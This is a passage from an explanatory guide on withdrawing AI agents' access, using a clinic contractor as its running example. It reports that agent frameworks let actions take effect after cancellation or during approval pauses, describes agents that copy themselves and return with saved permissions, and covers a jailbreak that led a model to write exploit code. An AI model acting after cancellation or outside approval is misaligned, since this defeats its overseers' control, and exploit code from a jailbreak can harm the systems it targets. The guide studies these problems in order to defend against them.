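Parecki warns that an attacker could use global revocation to lock people out, since each request is supposed to sign a user out of all devices. He recommends that the credential for sending these requests allow nothing else, and that each organisation be able to revoke only its own users' tokens. These limits would also limit the damage from an honest administrator's mistake.

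An imprecise message can also end the wrong people's sessions. Under the specification by Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, a session-revoked message can describe sessions by user, device or organisation, and it applies to every session that matches. A message that gives the contractor's identity and the clinic's name would end the contractor's sessions. If a programming error left out the contractor's identity, the same message could sign out the whole clinic.

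The clinic could make mistakes less harmful by suspending access before it cancels anything permanently. If the manager can restore a suspended account in a minute, there is less reason to delay the decision three hours to be certain about the contract. But restoring access has its own delays, and a doctor with an urgent referral may not be able to wait. The person who lost access has to notice, find someone with authority to restore it and wait for the change to reach every service.

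It helps if the person can find out why access ended. An introspection reply for a revoked token contains only "active: false", and Richer advises against adding a reason because it could disclose too much to the service that sent the query. A session-revoked message can indicate whether an administrator, the user, a policy or the system caused the revocation. It can also include separate explanations for administrators and the user, though the one for the user is optional.

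## What happens to agents and running tasks when permission is withdrawn?

Suppose that on day 40 every service receives the withdrawal and refuses the contractor's token. The contractor's agent may still have work under way that no longer needs the token. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, from September 2026, Zhu and Wang use the word *carrier* for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise a permission. At the clinic, these might include:

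| Carrier | At the clinic | Why revoking the agent's token may not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-task | A transcription agent is working through handwritten letters | It runs on another company's computers, under its own sign-in |
| Derived credential | The transcription agent has its own narrower token, which it got through the contractor's | The document store checks the new token and not the one it came from |
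| Queued message | A summary is waiting to go out by email | The mail server checked permission when it accepted the message |
| Scheduled job | A program fetches new letters at 2 a.m. | The scheduler starts it whether or not the agent is running |
| Prepared operation | A hospital is holding an appointment slot | Confirming the slot takes only a booking number |

A designer can close some of these routes, for example by having the authorisation server revoke derived tokens along with the original. Retries are harder to anticipate. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent may repeat an operation because it doesn't know whether the first attempt worked. If the mail server's acknowledgement gets lost, a summary sent on day 39 could go out again on day 41.

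### Cancelling is a request

Once an agent's permission is revoked, services should refuse requests that rely on it, but the agent may carry on with anything that doesn't need a token. Cancelling the agent's task is a separate step that signals running work to stop, and it may leave the agent with a valid token.

Two common standards for agents include a way to cancel work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents hand tasks to each other. According to Zhu and Wang, who consulted both specifications in September 2026, neither guarantees that cancelled work has stopped. MCP's draft extension for long tasks makes cancellation "eventually consistent", so a task's recorded status may temporarily differ from the actual state of the work. Version 1.0.0 of A2A specifies an attempt to cancel.

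Zhu and Wang don't regard this as a flaw, because no service can promise to stop something that has already passed the point of no return. The effect of a cancellation depends on how far the task has progressed. A service can usually discard a task it hasn't yet accepted. An accepted task may already be in a queue that survives a restart. A running task may have passed credentials to other agents, and one that is nearly finished may complete its last action before the cancellation arrives.

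### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps and includes controls for pausing or stopping them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks: the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan wrote very small workflows with no language model, so that any failure had to come from the framework. Khan also logged when each action took effect.

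| Control | What an operator would expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | No action takes effect after the framework reports that it has cancelled the run | In all six, at least one kind of tool completed its action afterwards |
| Timeout | No action takes effect after the deadline | In three, an action took effect after the reported timeout; CrewAI reported the timeout only once the late action had finished |
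| Pause for approval | Nothing consequential happens until the person decides | In all five that offer such a pause, a parallel action went ahead during it |
| Resuming after approval | Completed work doesn't run again | Both versions of LangGraph repeated it |

Whether cancellation worked depended on details that an operator would rarely see. Several Python frameworks could interrupt a tool that regularly handed control back to them, but not the same tool running on a separate thread. The practice manager could get the same "cancelled" message in both cases. OpenAI's framework avoided one such problem by not allowing timeouts on tools it couldn't interrupt.

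During an approval pause, the framework stops only the branch that requires approval, so a refusal can come too late to have any effect. Suppose one branch of the contractor's workflow requires a nurse's approval to go ahead, while a parallel branch sends the summary. The parallel branch keeps running, and the summary goes out before the nurse can answer.

These tests show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do. Khan also ran four real models on three tasks that tend to produce the approval problem, and an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened in none of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model and in 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, now an old model, with the other two models in between. On an existing benchmark of customer-service tasks, the two models Khan tested mostly took consequential steps one at a time, although GPT-4o combined two such steps in 9 of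 52 batches.

Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, including one from a LlamaIndex user whose cancelled job ran to the end. None described an action that took effect while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. Users may not notice when this happens, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it is rare.

### Three confirmations and a booked appointment

A framework with a perfect cancel button would still control only its own run. Zhu and Wang give an example in which work survives elsewhere, and it translates easily to the clinic. The contractor's agent has reserved an appointment at a hospital. It has also left a message for a booking agent, which runs on another company's server, to confirm the appointment and send the patient's summary. The contract then ends, and the practice manager does three things:

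1. The manager cancels the contractor's task and gets a reply that the cancellation succeeded.
2. The manager revokes the token, and the authorisation server confirms it.
3. The manager checks the contractor's computer and finds that the agent's process has gone.

Ten minutes later, the booking agent reaches the message in its queue, confirms the appointment and sends the summary. No system checks the revoked token, because the queue accepted the message while the token was valid and the hospital was already holding the slot.

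To prevent this, the clinic needs to stop the contractor's message and leave the booking agent running. Stopping every agent that the contractor's agent had used would also stop the bookings of a nurse who uses the same booking agent under a separate permission. If the manager left both the booking agent and the message alone, the agent would still do the contractor's job while running with the nurse's permission, which Zhu and Wang describe as laundering the old authority through a shared worker.

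### Retiring one permission across many services

Zhu and Wang call their goal *root-scoped authorisation quiescence*. The *root* is the grant at the start of a chain of permissions, in this case the contractor's. The root is quiescent when nothing that depends on it can cause another protected action, though work under other roots may continue. Their protocol gets there in five steps:

1. The clinic records in a permanent ledger that version 7 of the contractor's permission has ended. From then on, the issuer creates no new tokens or delegations under version 7. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already in transit.
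2. Every service that can carry out an action, such as the mail server or the hospital's booking system, sets up a barrier that refuses version 7.
3. Each service accounts for the carriers it holds. It closes them, moves them to another valid permission or issues receipts for actions it accepted before its barrier went up.
4. The clinic matches every message in transit to one recorded ending. Either a service accepted it and accounted for the resulting work, or a barrier refused it, or it expired.
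5. A verifier combines the services' signed reports into one verdict.

The first step doesn't block work already under way, so a service can still accept an action before its barrier is in place. Each service only has to determine whether it accepted the action before or after its own barrier, so the services don't need to agree on the exact time.

The fourth step is necessary because every service can report correctly that it has nothing left to do while a message is still travelling between two of them. The contractor's agent may have sent its message and closed its task before the message reached the booking agent's queue. Zhu and Wang require every message to have a unique identifier, because with a simple count, one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out. The following three sets have to match exactly:

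messages sent under the old permission = messages on the ledger's list = messages with a recorded ending

For shared work, the ledger records which combinations of permissions would be sufficient and which one the work is using. Suppose either the contractor's permission or the nurse's is enough for an appointment, which Zhu and Wang would write as {contractor}, {nurse}. If the contractor's permission ends, the job can move to the nurse's after a new authorisation decision, so the patient doesn't lose the slot. The job can't grow when it moves. If the appointment needs both permissions, written {contractor, nurse}, it can't continue once the contractor's has ended. The nurse's own bookings never depended on the contractor, so they continue.

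The verdict can be "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell". It is "not stopped" if any work is known to be still active, even if other information is missing. If no work is known to be active but some evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is "cannot tell". A timeout never changes either of these verdicts to "stopped".

Zhu and Wang prove that some services make the answer "cannot tell" unavoidable. Suppose the hospital's system can't list its pending jobs or refuse an old permission. The clinic would see the same evidence whether or not a job was waiting there, so a verifier that answered "stopped" would sometimes be wrong. With a verifier this cautious, one service that never responds can prevent the clinic from ever getting a positive verdict.

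Stopping a task also doesn't undo the work already done. If the hospital confirmed the appointment before its barrier took effect, the appointment stands. Cancelling it is a new action that needs its own permission, which the contractor no longer has. The clinic should decide in advance who will clean up unfinished work, since the person who understands it best may have just lost access.

### What the tests cover

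Zhu and Wang implemented the protocol and ran 17 test cases, all of which produced the outcomes they had specified. In the most informative cases, a worker process scheduled the same action each time, then acknowledged a cancellation before attempting it. The action went through in both cases with cancellation alone, and in the one case where they also retired the permission but set up no barrier. The service refused the action in both cases where they retired the permission and set up a barrier, so the barrier made the difference.

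A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered recorded runs in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the permission had ended. They recomputed the hashes each time so that the checker couldn't detect the change just by finding a mismatch, and it still rejected all 44.

This is good evidence that the program follows its design, but the test suite is small, and Zhu and Wang created the protocol, the cases and the checker. The tests ran locally, without outside services, and used harmless records in place of real actions. They argued from definitions that revoking a token or ending a process isn't enough, but didn't test either one. The tests didn't measure how often an agent's work continues after permission is withdrawn in practice.

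They also don't show that real providers could or would support the protocol. Its guarantee depends on every relevant service listing its pending work, enforcing a barrier and giving truthful receipts. An ordinary MCP or A2A cancellation reply provides none of this. The clinic could ask its own software supplier for these features, but it would have much less influence over a hospital's booking system.

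### Credentials that need a heartbeat

The clinic could instead use very short leases, which the gateway renews by sending a regular signal, or *heartbeat*. If the heartbeats stopped on day 40, the transcription agent and the 2 a.m. job would soon lose access. Zhu and Wang accept that this limits how long a permission can last after its controller disappears. But it works only where services keep checking the credential, so it would not stop the booking agent's message, which the queue had already accepted.

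Khan found a similar limit in Temporal, a system for running long jobs, where heartbeats also deliver cancellations. A tool that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and took no further action. Without heartbeats, the same tool completed its action after the caller had been told the job was cancelled. Heartbeats are therefore less useful for work that someone has already handed over than for work that regularly checks in.

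### Removing one link between agents

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should lose permission when someone withdraws a single delegation. They draw an arrow from each agent to every agent it authorises. If G is the whole graph and e is the arrow to remove, the agents that should lose permission are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents whose permission traces back to a trusted starting point, and "\" means "leaving out". An agent loses permission only if every route to it uses the removed arrow.

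Suppose the contractor's agent and the nurse's agent both authorise the booking agent, which in turn authorises a translation agent. If the clinic withdraws permission from the contractor's agent, the booking and translation agents keep their permission through the nurse's agent. A simpler method that stops every agent downstream of the contractor's agent would wrongly stop them both. If only the contractor's agent had authorised the booking agent, both should stop, but a method that searches only the clinic's records could miss the translation agent if it belonged to the hospital.

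Removing several arrows at once can also go wrong. If the clinic removes the contractor's and the nurse's arrows together, the booking agent should lose its permission. A program that calculates each removal separately will let the agent keep it, because each calculation still includes the other arrow.

In tests on LangGraph, VERA avoided cutting off agents that still had permission in all 320 shared-agent cases where stopping everything downstream would have done so. These cases came from 25 combinations of workflow and input, each repeated 20 times, so they cover far fewer than 320 distinct situations. The formula also assumes that one valid route to permission is enough, and would need changing where an agent needs two people's approval.

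VERA determines which agents keep their permission but doesn't deliver the withdrawal, so a correct decision could still fail to reach a service, as happened at the gateways that Liu and colleagues cut off in their later experiments. More importantly for the clinic, VERA doesn't determine what happens to jobs that agents have already accepted. In the nurse example, it would correctly leave the booking agent authorised, but the contractor's message would still be in that agent's queue.

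### Checking at the moment of effect

The service that carries out an action can also check permission immediately beforehand, as the last gateway does in Shajari's trading example. Khan built SoundGate to do this for agent frameworks. A tool must pass SoundGate's check just before it sends an email or changes a record, and once a run is cancelled, SoundGate blocks all further actions from it. When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 runs with real models through SoundGate, none took effect during the pause. The check added about a millisecond to each action.

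A tool that a developer forgets to connect to SoundGate bypasses the check, so Khan also tested operating system settings that block a tool from contacting anything except SoundGate. An unconnected tool then fails with a visible error instead of quietly sending the email. These settings cover actions over a network, but files and other local routes need further restrictions.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to agents that copy or rewrite themselves. Suppose the contractor's agent had made a copy that was offline on day 40. The copy comes back a week later with a permission it saved earlier. When it tries to send a summary, the service traces that permission back to the withdrawn grant and refuses. Restoring an older version of the agent doesn't help, because a restored version counts as a new agent and needs a new authorisation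 decision. The service checks the permission and commits to the action in one indivisible step, so a withdrawal can't arrive between the two. All 32 decisions in the paper's tests matched the specification, but the prototype doesn't verify who is making each request.

The four approaches would handle the contractor's queued booking differently:

| Approach | What happens to the booking | What the manager can find out | What it requires |
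|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat credentials | It goes ahead unless a later step checks the credential | How long a credential can outlast the final heartbeat | Services that check for expiry |
| Removing one link | The method doesn't cover it | Which agents should lose permission | Signed records of every delegation |
| A check at the moment of effect | The service refuses it | That the service refused this booking, but not what else is waiting | A check on every route to an action |
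| Zhu and Wang's protocol | A barrier refuses it, or a receipt shows that the hospital accepted it earlier | Whether the work has stopped, has not stopped or cannot be judged | Lists, barriers and receipts from every service |

The clinic should probably start with a check at the moment of effect, because it works even if nobody knows the message exists. The clinic can't install one in the hospital's system, but it could require every confirmation to pass through its own gateway. The booking agent would then have to return to the clinic for the last step, and the gateway could refuse a job that depended on the contractor's permission. Bookings would then depend on the gateway being available, which seems reasonable for messages that contain patients' details. The full protocol is worth the extra work mainly when the clinic has to assure someone else, such as a hospital or a regulator, that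 nothing can still act under the old permission.

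## What access cannot be taken back, or only from everyone at once?

The clinic's gateway can refuse the contractor because it can identify requests from the contractor's account. A provider can't remove only some users if it can't tell them apart from the rest. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models, and it switched both off for everyone.

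### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main requirement, that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere. Export controls normally restrict sending goods or technology abroad, but this one also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*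 (2026) reports that a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night, although the order didn't require it to cut off Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic left its older models running.

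Little is known about what happened to open sessions. In *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5*, Burns reports losing access to Fable while writing the article. Anthropic didn't say in its announcements whether it let requests in progress finish. An agent that relied on Fable 5 would have had no model for its next step, though an email it had already queued could still have gone out.

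Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or get them through someone else, according to Freifeld's Reuters report on the letter. The order came after Amazon reported that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused".

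Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases if the government treated every company the same way. It later reported that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

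That result, if correct, is a good answer to the claim that the jailbreak made Fable 5 unusually dangerous. But it comes from the company whose product was under suspicion, and it doesn't address whether foreign military users could reach the model. The two sides also disagree about the warning. Fortune's source said that Anthropic had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account unless the administration's request left out the reason. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that it had not needed their review.

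Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group had over 100 members. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services. Customers of cloud resellers waited longer.

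The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Lutnick attached conditions and Anthropic accepted them. Anthropic's published commitments include giving government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, telling officials about serious jailbreaks, and setting aside staff and computing power for joint research.

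Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the classifier flags more harmless coding requests than before. Customers therefore got back a product that behaved somewhat differently, and a grant that named only "Fable 5" would not have recorded the difference.

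### Why everyone lost access

A system can remove only the groups it can tell apart. Suppose it sorts accounts into groups using whatever it knows about them, and somebody orders it to remove every member of a set F. To be sure of complying, it has to remove each group that might contain a member of F:

removed(F) = the union of all groups g such that g might contain a member of F

A provider that doesn't know its users' nationalities can't cut off only foreign nationals, so it has to cut off everyone. Sorting accounts by location wouldn't have let American users keep their access, because accounts in the United States include those of foreign nationals who live there, and the order covered them too.

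The first stage of the return worked because the government changed the condition for access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the new letter, which allowed access for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Anthropic therefore no longer had to find out anyone's nationality, and it could tell which accounts belonged to a listed organisation.

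Providers could start collecting users' nationalities in case of another such order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that AI developers and their customers now need to consider such controls. They would be a heavy burden on the users of a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, who would all have to prove their citizenship because of a rule that might never return. Where a whole company's staff share one credential, the provider would also depend on the deployer to know their nationalities. It also isn't settled whether the law requires such checks. Harvard Law Review points out that it remains unclear whether a provider has exported anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply.

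The clinic can plan for this more easily because it already knows who employs each of its users. It could record the employer on every account. Then, if it ever had to revoke access for one agency's temporary staff, it could do so without affecting the nurses' access.

### Ending one customer's access by contract

Anthropic had to withdraw a model from everyone, but OpenAI tried to withdraw its models from one company, Cursor, whose programming tool offers models from several developers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, finished buying Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end the contract, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

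The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, so that developers could keep access as long as possible, but said it would give Cursor no new models in the meantime. Its reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter and xAI, two other Musk companies now part of SpaceX, had violated them before. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rules. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic and that the companies were talking, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026).

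The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the more capable Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement contains stronger protections over how people may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has explained these protections, and OpenAI has not said why it changed its mind.

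It is doubtful that the cut-off would have been complete. In a help page for developers, OpenAI described several ways to go on using its models inside Cursor:

| Route | Whose permission it relies on | After the contract ended |
|---|---|---|
| Models supplied by Cursor | Cursor's contract with OpenAI | Would stop |
| The developer's own OpenAI key | The developer's OpenAI account | Would continue in local chat and agent features |
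| OpenAI's Codex extension | The developer's ChatGPT subscription or OpenAI account | Would continue as a separate tool inside Cursor |
| Amazon Bedrock, Azure or another gateway | The developer's account with that company | Would continue in local chat and agent features |

The alternatives didn't cover autocomplete, agents running on Cursor's servers, or scheduled automations, because these features use only models that Cursor supplies or routes. A developer who depended on these features would have lost something even with a valid OpenAI key.

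OpenAI recommended these routes itself because it wanted to end its supply to SpaceX without punishing developers. But a developer with their own key would still have read OpenAI's outputs in an application that SpaceX owned. If OpenAI's worry was what SpaceX might do with those outputs, the cut-off would have addressed only part of it.

When a model is sold through resellers, excluding one customer is harder than withdrawing the model from everyone. Anthropic could stop Fable 5 on its own service and the big cloud services without anyone checking customers' identities, because nobody was supposed to have access. To exclude one company completely, a provider would need each reseller to recognise that company among its customers, even if it used a subsidiary's name or an employee's personal account.

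### Downloaded weights

Cursor also depended on a model that no provider could have cut off. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, relaying a CNBC report, says Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI.

Someone running downloaded weights never contacts the developer's server, so the developer can't cut off access by refusing requests. The developer could distribute the weights with a program that checks for permission over the internet, but the user controls the computer and could load them into a program without the check.

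The developer can't single out unauthorised copies either, because every copy contains the same numbers and produces the same hash. The hash can show that a file is Kimi K2.5, but not who downloaded it, whether they did so before the developer withdrew permission, or how many other copies exist. A developer that sells weights privately could give each customer a slightly different copy, which might help it trace a leak, but the leaked copy would still run.

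The remaining options are to stop hosting the file, end the licence and sue people who keep using it. These measures work on organisations that a court can find and that have something to lose. Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models, and the committees proposed banning models developed in China from federal information systems. Either step could end a good deal of use, but only if users complied, since neither Moonshot AI nor the US government can disable Kimi K2.5 remotely.

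Some deployers prefer published weights because nobody can withdraw them. A British MP noted that hospitals and researchers in the UK were already using Fable 5 when it went offline, and a former French prime minister, Édouard Philippe, warned that other people can unplug infrastructure they control. A hospital running published weights on its own computers would have been unaffected on 12 June. But if a published model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't withdraw it from anyone.

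### Releasing the key only to verified hardware

A developer could also let customers run a model on their own premises while keeping some power to withdraw it. It gives them the weights in encrypted form and releases the key only to hardware that proves it is running approved software. The method relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer that the processor isolates, so that not even the computer's owner should be able to read what is in its memory. It would work roughly like this for the clinic:

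1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the clinic the file. The key stays on the developer's key server.
2. The clinic's machine starts the approved software inside the isolated environment. The software generates a pair of keys there, one public and one secret.
3. The key server sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded. It signs a report containing that hash, the random number and the public key, using a signing key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. This report is called an *attestation*.
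5. The key server checks the signature, compares the hash with its list of approved software, and looks up whether the clinic still has permission. The random number shows that the report is not a recording of an earlier one.
6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report. Only the environment that holds the matching secret key can open it.
7. The software decrypts the weights in isolated memory and starts answering requests.

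Step 5 restores the check that ordinary downloaded weights lack. If the developer withdraws the clinic's permission, the server refuses the next request for a key. A copy of the encrypted file on another computer is useless without a key.

Withdrawal still isn't immediate, because the machine already has a key in memory. If the software fetches a key only when it starts, the clinic could keep the model running for months by not restarting the software. The approved software therefore has to hold the key on a lease and erase it if the server doesn't renew the lease. It also needs a clock the clinic can't control, since the clinic could otherwise extend the lease indefinitely by setting the clock back.

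The larger weakness is that the scheme has to keep a secret from the owner of the machine that holds it. Someone with physical access has time to open the case and attach equipment to the memory. A flaw in the approved software might let them read out the weights through an ordinary request. If they extract the processor's signing key, they can forge an attestation and have the server send the decryption key for the weights to their own program. A single success gives the attacker an unencrypted file of weights that works anywhere, which puts the developer back in Moonshot AI's position.

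The scheme seems most useful for a limited number of known customers who have contracts and a reputation to protect. It suits published models badly, because people download open weights partly to inspect and change them, and a system that runs only approved software on hidden weights rules out most of that.

### Outputs that stay behind

Even a perfect withdrawal of access only prevents new requests. By day 40, the contractor has 39 days of summaries, perhaps including copies on a laptop. These are ordinary text files that the contractor can open without a model or token. The clinic can delete the copies in its own document store, but it has to rely on the contract and the contractor's honesty for any on the laptop.

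Outputs can also transfer some of a model's abilities to another model. A company can send a model thousands of questions, save the answers and train its own model to answer in the same way, which is known as *distillation*. Once trained, the new model runs on its own weights, so it still works if the provider cancels the company's key.

OpenAI's planned cut-off of Cursor would have had the same limit. It could have stopped SpaceX from collecting more outputs by that route, but it couldn't have removed anything a model had already learned from earlier outputs.

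A provider can try to detect copying on this scale while it is happening, and can forbid it by contract, as the December agreement may do. Afterwards, the provider would have to prove where the training data came from and persuade a court to order the other company to delete its model. If that company had already published the weights, deleting its own copy would achieve little.

### Personal data in a trained model

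The patients in the referral letters have a different problem, and how serious it is depends on whether anyone trains a model on the letters. When the contractor's agent sends a letter to be summarised, the model's weights don't change. The provider may keep a copy of the request, as Anthropic does for 30 days with Fable 5, and can then delete it like any other file. If the provider trains a model on the letter, the letter slightly alters a very large number of weights, along with millions of other documents, so the model contains no separate record of the letter to delete.

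*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a "temporality problem". Part of it is that people give consent at one moment but can't withdraw it in the same way, because their data's influence persists in the model's parameters. Pistilli and Trevelin consider extracting that influence technically hard, and perhaps impossible at a large scale. They conclude that AI developers very likely don't respect people's GDPR rights to withdraw consent and have their data deleted.

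The problem grows as developers build new models from old ones. A company may further train someone else's model without having seen the original training data. If a patient asks that company to remove her letter, it may be unable to find out whether the letter was in that data.

The most reliable remedy is to delete the letter from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Pistilli and Trevelin warn that this is slow and expensive, and may still leave residual effects. Such effects are plausible if another copy of the letter remains in the data, or if the developer trains the new model partly on the old one's outputs. Otherwise, the new model has learned nothing from the letter. A developer would have to repeat months of work each time somebody changed their mind, so it would at best collect such requests and deal with them in the next version.

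Quicker methods, known as *machine unlearning*, adjust a finished model's weights to reduce the influence of chosen data. It is hard to test whether they worked, because a model may stop giving a patient's address when asked directly but still give it when the question is reworded or after a little more training. A provider can also filter outputs that contain the patient's name. This may protect her quite well in practice, but it doesn't change the weights.

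Both methods also depend on the provider controlling the model. A provider that hosts its model can replace it with a retrained version, and every customer's next request will go to the new one. If the provider has published the weights, old copies will still contain whatever the model learned from the letter. The clinic should find out whether a provider trains on customers' data before the contractor sends the first letter, because cancelling the key on day 40 won't undo any training that has already happened.

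## How can a log of model access be made complete and hard to alter?

Suppose a hospital asks the clinic whether the contractor's agent sent a particular patient's letter to a model on day 12. The grant can't settle this, because it shows only what the agent had permission to do. The clinic needs a record made that day, with some assurance that nobody has changed it since (*integrity*) and that it includes every request (*completeness*). Cryptography can provide very good evidence of integrity. Completeness is much harder to establish, because a missing entry leaves nothing to examine.

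### What one entry contains

The gateway's entry for that letter might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 48,213 |
| Time | Day 12, received 10:42:07, answered 10:42:15 |
| Account | The contractor's gateway account |
| Agent | The referral-summary agent, acting for the contractor |
| Grant | The contractor's 90-day grant, first version |
| Model | The model and version that the provider reported with its answer |
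| Request | Hash of the letter and the instructions |
| Response | Hash of the summary |
| Tools called | Document store, read letter 3,381, with the store's own request number |
| Decision | Allowed by the gateway under the grant; nobody saw a prompt |
| Previous entry | Hash of entry 48,212 |

The entry records which model answered because it may differ from the one the agent requested. Fable 5, for example, passes some requests to an older model. The decision field shows whether a person, a classifier or a fixed rule let the request through. Refused requests need entries too, since a run of refusals on day 41 would show that the contractor's agent was still sending requests.

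Storing hashes instead of text keeps patients' details out of the log. If the hospital supplies the letter and the instructions, the clinic can hash them and compare the result with the log entry, but it can't recover a lost letter from a hash. Hashing alone protects short, predictable requests poorly, because someone could hash likely guesses until one matched. Adding a random value to each request before hashing, and storing that value separately, prevents this.

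If the gateway writes a log entry only after the model answers, a crash between the answer and the write loses the entry. If it writes only beforehand, the log may show a request that never reached the model. Writing two linked entries, one for the attempt and one for the outcome, solves both problems but makes the log longer. The clinic must also choose whether the gateway should fail open when the log is unavailable, letting some requests through unrecorded, or fail closed, blocking requests until the log is back.

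### Four places to record

| Where the log is | What it can record well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user's program | Local commands, files opened and the user's answers to prompts | Use of any other program, and anything after the user turns logging off |
| The clinic's gateway | The account, agent and grant behind each request | Requests sent to the provider with another key, and what the agent does on the contractor's computer |
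| The provider's model server | Every request to that server, by whatever route, and the version that ran | The person behind a shared key, and what happened to the answer |
| The called service, such as the document store | The files that the agent actually read or changed | The instructions that led to the action and, often, the fact that a model was involved |

Claude Code is an example of a user's program that does its own logging. The CodeNote blog post *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan* lists the events Claude Code can send to an organisation's monitoring system. These events record the length of each prompt, the tools used and whether someone accepted or rejected a tool call, and they can optionally include the full text of prompts. According to the post, Anthropic warns that they do not replace audit logs.

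A provider's log may not cover all of the provider's own products. An archived copy of a help page from March 2026 shows that neither Anthropic's audit log nor its Compliance API, a service for retrieving such records, covered Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic therefore told organisations that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated tasks. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced a beta that closed this gap. A session record now combines the prompts, responses and tool calls with a verified user ID and timestamps. The beta still excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.

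A log can also be incomplete because it was turned on late. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, the Chinese edition of its FAQ, the activity feed keeps events for six years but contains nothing from before the organisation first enabled the API. The feed omits the text of prompts and responses, which an organisation has to retrieve separately.

The clinic should probably start by logging access at its gateway, where it can identify both the contractor and the grant. It should also keep the document store's log, because the store's request number links the two logs. A disagreement between the logs is often the first sign that one is incomplete.

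### Linking entries with hashes

The last field in the clinic's entry makes the log a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone changes the patient in entry 2, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. Correcting the stored hash changes the hash of entry 3, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. To hide the change, the forger has to rewrite every later entry.

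An administrator who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash, which takes an ordinary computer only seconds for a million short entries. The chain helps only if someone outside the administrator's control has a copy of a later hash. That hash, usually 32 bytes, commits the clinic to everything logged before it.

Checking a chain is slow and exposes a lot of information. To show that entry 1 belongs to a chain of 1,000,000 entries, the clinic would have to hand over the other 999,999 so that the hospital could recompute each link. Most of those entries would concern other people's patients.

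A *Merkle tree* avoids this by arranging the hashes in pairs. Take a log of eight entries, and write H for the hash function and "‖" for joining two pieces of data end to end:

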